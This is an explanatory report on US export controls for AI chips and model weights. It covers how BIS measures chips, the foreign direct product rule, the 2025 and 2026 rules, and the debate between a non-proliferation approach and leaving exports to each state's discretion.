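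- Similar controls covered equipment for making advanced chips, and anything under BIS's authority that was going to a Chinese plant that made them.
- American citizens and companies needed a licence to help such plants, even with foreign equipment, and even if they could not find out what the chips were for.

BIS expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year and the supercomputer control to add five. The one notable exception to the presumption of denial was for companies from the United States or friendly countries that ran chip plants in China. Officials would consider their applications for manufacturing equipment case by case.

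The United States imposed its chip control alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to replace it with a multilateral control if a supplier group adopted one, but the obvious group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, needs the agreement of every member, including Russia. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also weakened the presumption of denial by moving some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review for China.

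### How BIS measures a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. BIS measures how fast a chip can do this with total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as two operations.

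Bit length matters because many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Without the multiplication, the same chip would have two very different scores. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, shows how the sum works:

- With 16-bit numbers it performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.
- With 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

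If the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but BIS does not use those higher speeds.

The main threshold is 4,800 TPP. The H100 has more than three times that, while its predecessor, the A100, is only slightly above it at about 5,000.

The 2022 rule set a second limit, on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections but much the same processing power. Sidley's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* covers the two rules that BIS published in reply on 25 October 2023, one for chips and supercomputers and one for manufacturing equipment. BIS dropped the connection speed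 limit, so processing power alone could put a chip on the list.

It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could make small chips that each fell below 4,800 TPP, and customers could wire many of them together, much as Chinese buyers in the 1990s had added processor boards to American computers. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92; the H100's density is about 19. A lower band covers some slower or less dense chips, and Nvidia designed another product for China, the H20, to fall just below one of that band's limits.

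### A British design, a Taiwanese factory and a Malaysian buyer

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. A rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss these chips. The United States therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the "immediate product" of using a technology or a piece of software.

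Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 10,000, a Taiwanese factory makes it, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys it. Even if no American company takes part and the chip never enters the United States, the Taiwanese exporter still has to work out whether American law restricts the sale.

The rating of 10,000 TPP puts the chip on the American control list. The exporter must then check how the chip was made. A chip meets a condition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* if its designers used certain American software, or if the factory contains one essential piece of equipment, even a testing machine, that is itself the product of certain American technology. Factories that make the most advanced chips all depend on American machines, so in practice almost every AI chip meets this condition.

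A late-2024 version of the rule covered a foreign-made chip if it was going to one of several groups of listed countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. BIS later extended the rule to all destinations and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), kept that scope in November 2026. The chip in the example therefore falls under American regulations wherever it goes.

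That alone does not mean the sale needs a licence. The Taiwanese exporter could normally ship the chip to a German company serving German customers without one. But exports to Malaysia have needed a licence since 19 November 2026, so the exporter must apply to Washington.

The controls also cover chip designs sent out of China. Since October 2022, a Chinese company that uses American software to design an advanced AI chip has needed an American licence to send the files to a factory in Taiwan, because doing so exports technology from China. Since a factory cannot tell from a design file who will use the finished chip, BIS tells manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS limited how manufacturers can rebut that presumption, depending on where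 the designer or its parent company is based.

In the Malaysian example, the chip leaves from Taiwan, so exporter's discretion would ordinarily belong to the Taiwanese government. Yet the sale would break American law even if that government approved it. The nuclear suppliers also attach conditions that follow their goods abroad, but they rely on assurances that the buyer's government gives before the sale. The United States applies the foreign direct product rule without any other government's consent. Foreign factories comply largely because they need American machines, spare parts and software, which BIS could cut off by putting the factories on the Entity List.

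BIS said in 2022 that it needed this reach because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, and ordinary export controls would not have kept them from the Chinese organisations it was worried about. It applied a version of the rule to 28 of those organisations, including the supercomputing centres it had listed since 2015, so that many more foreign-made goods needed a licence if any of the 28 was involved.

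### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden presidency, BIS extended its licensing requirements worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding described the rule's aim as keeping chips and models from countries of concern while letting low-risk countries and approved companies have them.

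The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | More than 100, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil | A cap on each country's total imports |
| Arms-embargoed states and Macau | More than 20, including China, Russia and Iran | Licence applications normally refused |

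For each country in the middle group, the cap was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence, and these small orders did not count against the cap. A cloud company could obtain far more if BIS approved its security and reporting. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

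The groups resemble the four computer tiers of 1996, but the 1996 limits applied to the speed of each machine, so a country could buy any number of machines below the limit. The 2025 caps limited how much a country could buy in total. They also went beyond nuclear practice, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no mechanism for limiting supply. Poland and Switzerland faced a cap although nobody had accused them of misusing chips.

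The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and are enough to run it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the controls covered only closed weights, meaning those the developer has not published. The threshold was 10^26 operations in training, which would take ten thousand H100 chips about 17 weeks at their full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, and in practice perhaps two or three times as long. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one.

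The caps never came into use. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because it had also written some of BIS's earlier guidance into law. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the rule, including the list entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule and an exemption for some chip manufacturing.

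### Licences by letter

On 12 June 2026, five months before BIS deleted the entry for model weights, the Commerce Department sent letters requiring licences for the two most advanced models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic withdrew the models, and access resumed on 1 July. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, examined the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order of the same month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's title nevertheless describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

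Under American export rules, officials can impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a general rule. Under the supercomputer control of 2022, for example, BIS may notify an exporter that a sale needs a licence because of "an unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use, the same phrase that the nuclear suppliers use for dual-use goods. BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Nvidia received letters about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before the general rule, and about the H20 in April 2025.

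A letter lets a government act on a new danger within days and reverse itself as quickly, as the United States did here after less than three weeks. But other developers cannot read the criteria in advance, as they can with a list, so they cannot tell which of their own models might prompt the next letter. The 2025 controls on model weights had at least set a numerical threshold.

What counts as an export is also less clear for a model than for a chip. When someone abroad queries a model on an American server, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on the server. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that it is not an export when foreigners use commercial software on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.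 Requiring a licence for ordinary online use of a model would go further than this position. Sending the weights to a foreign server is much more clearly an export.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, train a model there and take it back to China.

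On 16 November 2026, as President Trump left for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he was due to meet President Xi Jinping. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round the existing chip controls "through remote computing arrangements". Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department over reports that officials had ignored chip smuggling.

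#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The rule is an end-use control on the chips themselves and does not classify renting out a chip as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed state, or to their foreign subsidiaries. More than 20 states are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

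At 15,800 TPP each, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia often sells H100s in servers of eight, so a data centre would reach the limit with 95 servers. With the newer B200, rated at about 36,000 TPP, it would reach the limit with about 330 chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of companies that train leading models. At full theoretical speed, it would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS used as its threshold for model weights in 2025. The stated purpose of the limit is to keep companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The limit is low enough to also catch far smaller training runs and a good deal of computing unrelated to training. BIS exempted one large commercial use, the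 recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work and data over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the control by dividing 2,000 chips among three linked buildings. The control also applies if a data centre first serves only local customers and later takes on Chinese ones. A supplier cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign-made server, although American rules ignore a small share of American content in many goods.

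The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, not to each customer. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, as long as none had many other customers from embargoed states. Chips split up this way would be of little use for training one large model, because they have to exchange data constantly during training. They would work much better for answering users' questions, since separate machines can handle separate questions.

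Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot repossess the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but it can stop the operator from buying more. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable".

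#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that buyers there will pass chips on to others. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

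An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. One practical reason is that BIS can enforce its rules more easily against a company with an American parent. But the Malaysian company needs a licence because of where it and its owners are based, regardless of its own record, and this kind of distinction conflicts with the claim of equal access.

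With the Diffusion Rule gone, BIS also restored the licence requirements that had applied before it to a wider set of countries. For an H100, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Where the chip is going | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| China, other arms-embargoed states and Macau | Yes |
| Other countries on BIS's lists of security and missile concerns, which have long included Vietnam and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
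| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has an American parent and the exporter reports the sale |
| Most other countries, including Germany and Japan | No, unless the buyer is based in an embargoed state or Macau, or has a parent there, or the data centre serves such companies above 12,000,000 TPP |

Governments as well as companies may face consequences. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. The United States therefore expects other governments to help enforce a rule they did not make.

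The details may still change, because BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete shipments already on their way. On 5 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The firm expected that Chinese laboratories might train their models at home and run them in data centres abroad.

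## The case for putting non-proliferation first

Refusing exports costs suppliers business, but people who put non-proliferation first think it is worth the loss. President Gerald Ford's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) gave the classic version of their view: "avoidance of proliferation must take precedence over economic interests". Ford put off commercial reprocessing of plutonium in the United States and asked all suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years.

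The argument runs as follows:

1. Some technologies let whoever holds them do catastrophic harm to others.
2. A buyer needs only one seller, so a single careless supplier undoes everyone else's restraint.
3. A government can promise peaceful use, but it cannot bind the governments that come after it.
4. Suppliers should therefore refuse a sale unless they are satisfied that it will not help a dangerous capability spread.

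The conclusion extends the nuclear suppliers' 1994 principle to any technology that fits the first premise. It also depends on the judgement that a mistaken sale is worse than a mistaken refusal, because a supplier that refuses to sell a reprocessing plant can still sell it a year later but may never get the plant back after selling it.

### One seller is enough

Suppose that ten suppliers decide independently whether to sell to a dangerous buyer, and each is 5 per cent likely to say yes. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody sells. In general, with N suppliers that each have a probability p of selling:

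chance of at least one sale = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this formula to show that the problem arises even when everyone means well. In its model, several people each estimate whether an action would benefit the world, and go ahead if they think it would. A single person would misjudge one moderately harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The paper's historical example is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which the four governments thought to know it had all kept secret. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

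Real suppliers are not equally careful. If nine of them each have a 1 per cent chance of selling and the tenth has a 40 per cent chance, the chance that at least one sells is 45 per cent. Eliminating the risk from the nine lowers it only to 40 per cent, while halving the tenth supplier's chance lowers it to 27 per cent. This is why supporters of putting non-proliferation first care so much about common standards. President Ford complained that some suppliers were offering looser conditions to win orders, and concluded that even the United States could not control the spread of reprocessing by itself.

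The 40 per cent figure assumes that suppliers do not influence one another. The risk should be lower if they consult before selling, as the nuclear suppliers do, but it rises if each expects a rival to take the order anyway. For example, Gary Milhollin warned in The Washington Post in 1990 that if the United States broke its supercomputer agreement with Japan, the two might race to sell to developing countries.

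The formula also assumes that the sale is harmful. When an action is beneficial, a lone dissenter who ignores the others' excessive caution helps everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors add that the reverse problem arises wherever one member can block a decision, because a single overly cautious member can then stop a beneficial action. Supplier groups that need consensus, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, have this weakness.

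### What a buyer's promise is worth

President Ford feared that countries with no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons would later feel forced to acquire them because others had. A supplier that checks only a buyer's present intentions would miss this danger.

Milhollin argued that buyers were already breaking their word. Brazil had promised to let the IAEA inspect nuclear equipment from West Germany, but had not reported any of the deliveries over ten years. Israel had rejected Norway's requests to check on heavy water it had supplied for peaceful use. India was threatening to declare that plutonium from two American-supplied reactors was free for use in weapons, based on a reading of the sales agreement that Milhollin called absurd. He was campaigning against computer sales to all three countries, so this is one side's account. It also mostly concerns governments evading existing inspections,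 a different problem from a later government changing its mind.

Taken literally, the third premise would rule out selling to anyone, because any government can change. Supporters therefore have to ask how likely a change is and what the buyer could do with the goods afterwards. Ford's answer was to sell fuel instead of the plants that make it. He thought customers who gave up enrichment and reprocessing had a right to reliable supplies. If a later government broke the bargain, suppliers could stop the next delivery.

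### A rule for every state

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines apply only to governments that choose to adopt them. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council went further. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* relies on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all member states when it finds a threat to peace. Every state must:

- give no support to terrorists or other non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
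- pass and enforce laws forbidding such actors to make, acquire or transfer these weapons;
- control the weapons and related materials within its territory, including through licensing of exports and re-exports, checks on end users, and penalties.

The last duty covers more than terrorism. Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that it applies to all such weapons and materials and is not limited to private buyers.

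Resolution 1540 is the strongest case of non-proliferation overriding national choice. It requires every state to have export controls, even one that has never joined the NPT or a supplier group. At the vote, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the American representative warned that terrorists would exploit weak export laws, and said that all states therefore needed adequate controls, "not just States parties to a specific treaty or supplier regime".

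However, the resolution requires governments to be able to refuse sales without specifying which ones to refuse, so it limits their discretion over exports only a little. It also leaves the claim to equal access formally intact, because it preserves rights under the weapons treaties and says that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation.

Many states still objected to how the Council was making the rule. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at an open debate six days before the vote (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world, but accepted the measure as an exception. Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. The Philippines noted that it had no such weapons to spread but would have the same duties as countries that made them.

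Spain, a sponsor, openly described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community" and therefore wanted broad consultation and preferably consensus. France answered that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties.

India, which had no seat on the Council, objected most sharply. Its ambassador, Nambiar, wrote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004) that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. India would not accept outside rules that infringed its sovereignty. The letter nevertheless gave the resolution general support. Pakistan also held that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", but it voted in favour after the sponsors revised the text three times. The resolution passed by 15 votes to none.

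None of these states claimed a right to let terrorists buy weapons. The vote is good evidence that governments agreed on the narrow aim of preventing such purchases, but much weaker evidence that they would let the Council impose controls on other technologies. The resolution does not require states to control AI as such. A supercomputer that could help design nuclear weapons might count as related material if it is on a national control list, but the resolution does not specify which computers a state must list.

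### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply the argument to AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect AI to help small groups engineer pathogens or attack power grids, which would satisfy the first premise. Their case rests on forecasts and on tests of what models can do, whereas nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities when the first control lists were written.

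*Superintelligence Strategy* directs non-proliferation at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. It relies on deterrence to restrain the great powers, each of which could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI.

The authors' goal is to know where every advanced chip is. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with good records could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. A chip could also estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. The authors expect some smugglers to defeat such features, so they see them as a supplement to export controls.

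Model weights need different protection. Anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a file once it is public. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree never to allow the release of weights for models as capable as expert virologists. They would guard unreleased weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the best foreign spies. Keeping those spies out could take years and would drive away many researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. For models that the public can use, they favour refusing dangerous requests, checking customers' identities, and making developers partly liable for serious misuse.

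Some advocates of non-proliferation think China might cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials because neither country wanted to lose track of them. If the United States guarded chips as carefully as uranium, China might see similar reasons to do so.

This argument supports tracking chips better than it supports denying them to China, which the paper treats as a superpower to be deterred. Current American policy goes further than the paper's stated aim by restricting sales to nearly all Chinese customers. But the paper's example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that diverts chips to China, so the paper does not fully separate tracking chips from denying them to China.

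### Weights, algorithms and secrecy

Chips are only one ingredient of AI, and some proposals would also restrict knowledge. One comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers AI far smarter than humans an extinction risk. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. It would also direct chip export controls mainly at states that stayed outside it, as would the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

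One proposed treaty would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unmonitored. Its drafters argue that better algorithms would defeat any limit on computing unless algorithms are also controlled. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it unobserved. If the need fell sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable.

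*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to stop AI systems from carrying on the prohibited research. Governments could prevent companies from building models able to do it, perhaps by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. They could also tighten security and regulate the release of weights to keep existing models of this kind from spreading. Companies would keep their algorithms and most valuable data secret, and officials would review some research before publication. The precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, or "born secret".

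Secrecy would be hard to maintain. Scher concedes that an important algorithm may be a small piece of knowledge, and that company security probably could not withstand a capable state. Researchers also need little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is far below the American limit for data centres serving Chinese customers.

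Any researcher who knows a method could pass it on. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to the most advanced AI. If 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a method, the chance that somebody does is 63 per cent. Supporters can take this as a reason for strict secrecy, but it also suggests that secrecy would delay the spread of ideas more than prevent it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

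An earlier proposal was far more modest. In *Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, Stewart (2022) recommended controlling trained models and training data only if they were developed for particular military uses or for weapons of mass destruction.

### Suppliers as judges in their own cause

When a buyer must satisfy the supplier before a sale, the supplier decides whether the sale goes ahead, and it may be the buyer's rival. Stewart observed that export controls had been fairly neutral between countries since the Cold War, but that competition with China was making them more like sanctions. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips cannot easily tell whether officials are worried about weapons or about competition.

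One reply is that suppliers can publish their criteria. In 1990 American rules listed five criteria for countries that wanted to import computers: membership of the NPT, inspection of all nuclear activities, a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, public support for non-proliferation, and general cooperation on it. Outsiders could check the first two. But the United States had a say in the third, as a party to the agreement, and the last two left much to its officials' judgment.

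Milhollin's account suggests another reply, that suppliers are often biased towards selling. He described the Commerce and State Departments as pushing for supercomputer exports under heavy lobbying from IBM and Cray. A government that refuses sales its own companies want probably has a real concern about the buyer. But this argument is less convincing when the refusal also holds back a rival's industry, as chip controls on China may do.

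Requiring several suppliers to agree would be a better safeguard, because they are less likely to share a rival. President Ford wanted common standards that both suppliers and customers accepted. The United States had no such check when it imposed its chip controls alone in 2022.

### The exemption of the strongest

Pakistan's ambassador's second objection at the vote on Resolution 1540 was that the Security Council cannot enforce the obligations of its five nuclear-armed members with vetoes, because they can block its decisions. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2005) accepted part of this complaint. He saw a strong moral case for stopping further proliferation, whatever Iran or North Korea claimed as sovereign states, but said the nuclear powers also had an obligation to keep reducing the role of their weapons. He did not think they had to disarm promptly if that would make the world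 less stable.

In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, rejected the complaint of unfairness. He argued that if nuclear weapons threaten humanity's survival, it hardly matters whether their distribution is fair, and giving them to more countries would not help. He called an unfair arrangement that averts catastrophe "a perfectly good solution". This is a strong answer to anyone who wants more nuclear-armed states, but it does not justify the present owners in keeping their weapons, which Ford treated as a separate moral question. The argument is harder to apply to AI chips, because a country that cannot buy them loses medical research and ordinary business uses as well as any weapons.

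Supporters can also answer the objection by proposing limits on the strongest states. President Ford delayed reprocessing at home and offered to put surplus American civil plutonium under international storage once the IAEA had a broadly representative system. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose less restraint, since their superpowers would keep advanced AI and hold back mainly for fear of sabotage. Under the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else and accept checks on their compliance, and the United States would give up its lead. But the two countries would initially control the treaty's governing council, so other states would have little power to change the limits.

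## The case for leaving exports to each state's discretion

A government can also treat export controls as an ordinary part of its foreign and economic policy. On this view, an exporting state may refuse a sale to keep weapons from spreading or to protect an industry, and it may approve one in return for money or a diplomatic concession. It does not need a reason that other states have agreed to. Governments act on this view more often than they defend it as a principle. The Trump administration has to some extent done both in its handling of AI chip sales to China since 2025.

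### No general duty to sell

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in 1986 that a state need not keep up trade with another country "longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels, the mining of Nicaraguan ports, and a trade embargo that President Reagan declared on 1 May 1985.

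The United States still lost on the embargo. Its 1956 treaty with Nicaragua promised freedom of commerce and navigation, and either side had to give a year's written notice to end it. Washington gave notice on the day it declared the embargo, and the court found that the United States could not shut Nicaraguan ships out of its ports during that year. But the court held that a 90 per cent cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota did not defeat the purpose of the treaty, and that ending economic aid could do so only in exceptional circumstances, because aid is voluntary.

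A state is free to stop trading unless it has given up that freedom by treaty. How much of it exporting states have given up in newer trade treaties depends largely on the security exceptions in those treaties.

The judgment supports exporter's discretion only for a state that wants to stop trading. It does not support a state that wants to sell something dangerous, and the NPT and Resolution 1540 already restrict such sales. It also gives no state a say over what leaves another's territory. Anyone who defends exporter's discretion consistently should be uneasy about the foreign direct product rule, since Taiwan's government has as good a claim to control exports from Taiwan as the American government has to control exports from California.

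### Accountability, speed and influence

Voters can remove a government that licenses a sale that later harms them, but they cannot remove the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which does not publish figures on its members' refusals. American legislators can also find out what officials have approved, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, describes this requirement and announces such a request from two Democrats about chip sales to China.

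On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the same act to publish licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. His committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. But the public learned of the licences about six months after the last one was granted, and just after the congressional elections. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish proposed rules for comment before adopting them. Foreign buyers, who bear much of the burden of a refusal, cannot vote in US elections.

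The same exemption makes unilateral controls fast. BIS's rule on H200 chips took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published. A change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list would have had to wait for consensus. However, in the policy statement of the 2018 act, Congress declared that multilateral controls are the most effective, and that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective.

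Selling under licence may also give a supplier influence that it would lose by refusing to sell. A customer that builds its data centres around American chips will want more of them, and its engineers would have to adapt their programs to use another maker's hardware. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar case in a bureau statement, saying that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

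### From weapons to technological leadership

Even in 1979, American export law had purposes besides keeping weapons from spreading. The Export Administration Act of that year covered goods that would significantly improve a potential adversary's military capabilities, but also allowed controls for foreign policy reasons and to keep scarce resources available at home, according to the National Academies Press' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The 2018 act has a much longer list. Among other things, officials are to use controls to:

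- keep items out of weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure;
- preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States;
- strengthen the American defence industry;
- carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights;
- meet international commitments, including those made in supplier groups.

According to a separate paragraph, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. This aim is very different from non-proliferation, which seeks to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The United States can stay ahead even if its rivals become far more capable than they were.

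Officials can use the leadership aim to justify either approving or refusing a chip sale. In support of approval, they can cite the same paragraph, which states that American companies must be competitive in world markets and requires officials to keep checking that controls do not damage the country's lead. Elsewhere the act directs the president to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers, which an official could cite to block the same sale. The act allows the government to use these powers only to further all of its stated objectives, but these are so many and varied that this probably rules out very little.

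### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on technological leadership when it relaxed its policy on China in January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified, but Nvidia's newer B200 did not. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has larger and faster memory.

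To get this review, an exporter had to certify that:

- it would ship no more units of the chip to China and Macau than half the number it had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the sale would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed;
- the sale broke none of the rules on military users, and the buyer would screen its own customers to keep forbidden ones from using the chips remotely;
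- an independent American laboratory, with no stake in the deal, would check each shipment before it left the United States, though it could do so by testing a sample.

If American customers had received 800,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia could have sent up to 400,000 to China.

The easier review applied only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. Since a Taiwanese company makes the H200, Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States first, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route let the government take a share of the sale through an import tariff.

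Only the conditions on military users and customer screening resemble those a nuclear supplier would impose. The limits on volume and supply put American buyers first, and BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Selling an older chip while keeping the newest ones at home can preserve a lead, but it does much less to hold back a weapons laboratory, which can run its simulations on a two-year-old chip.

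### Approved, not shipped

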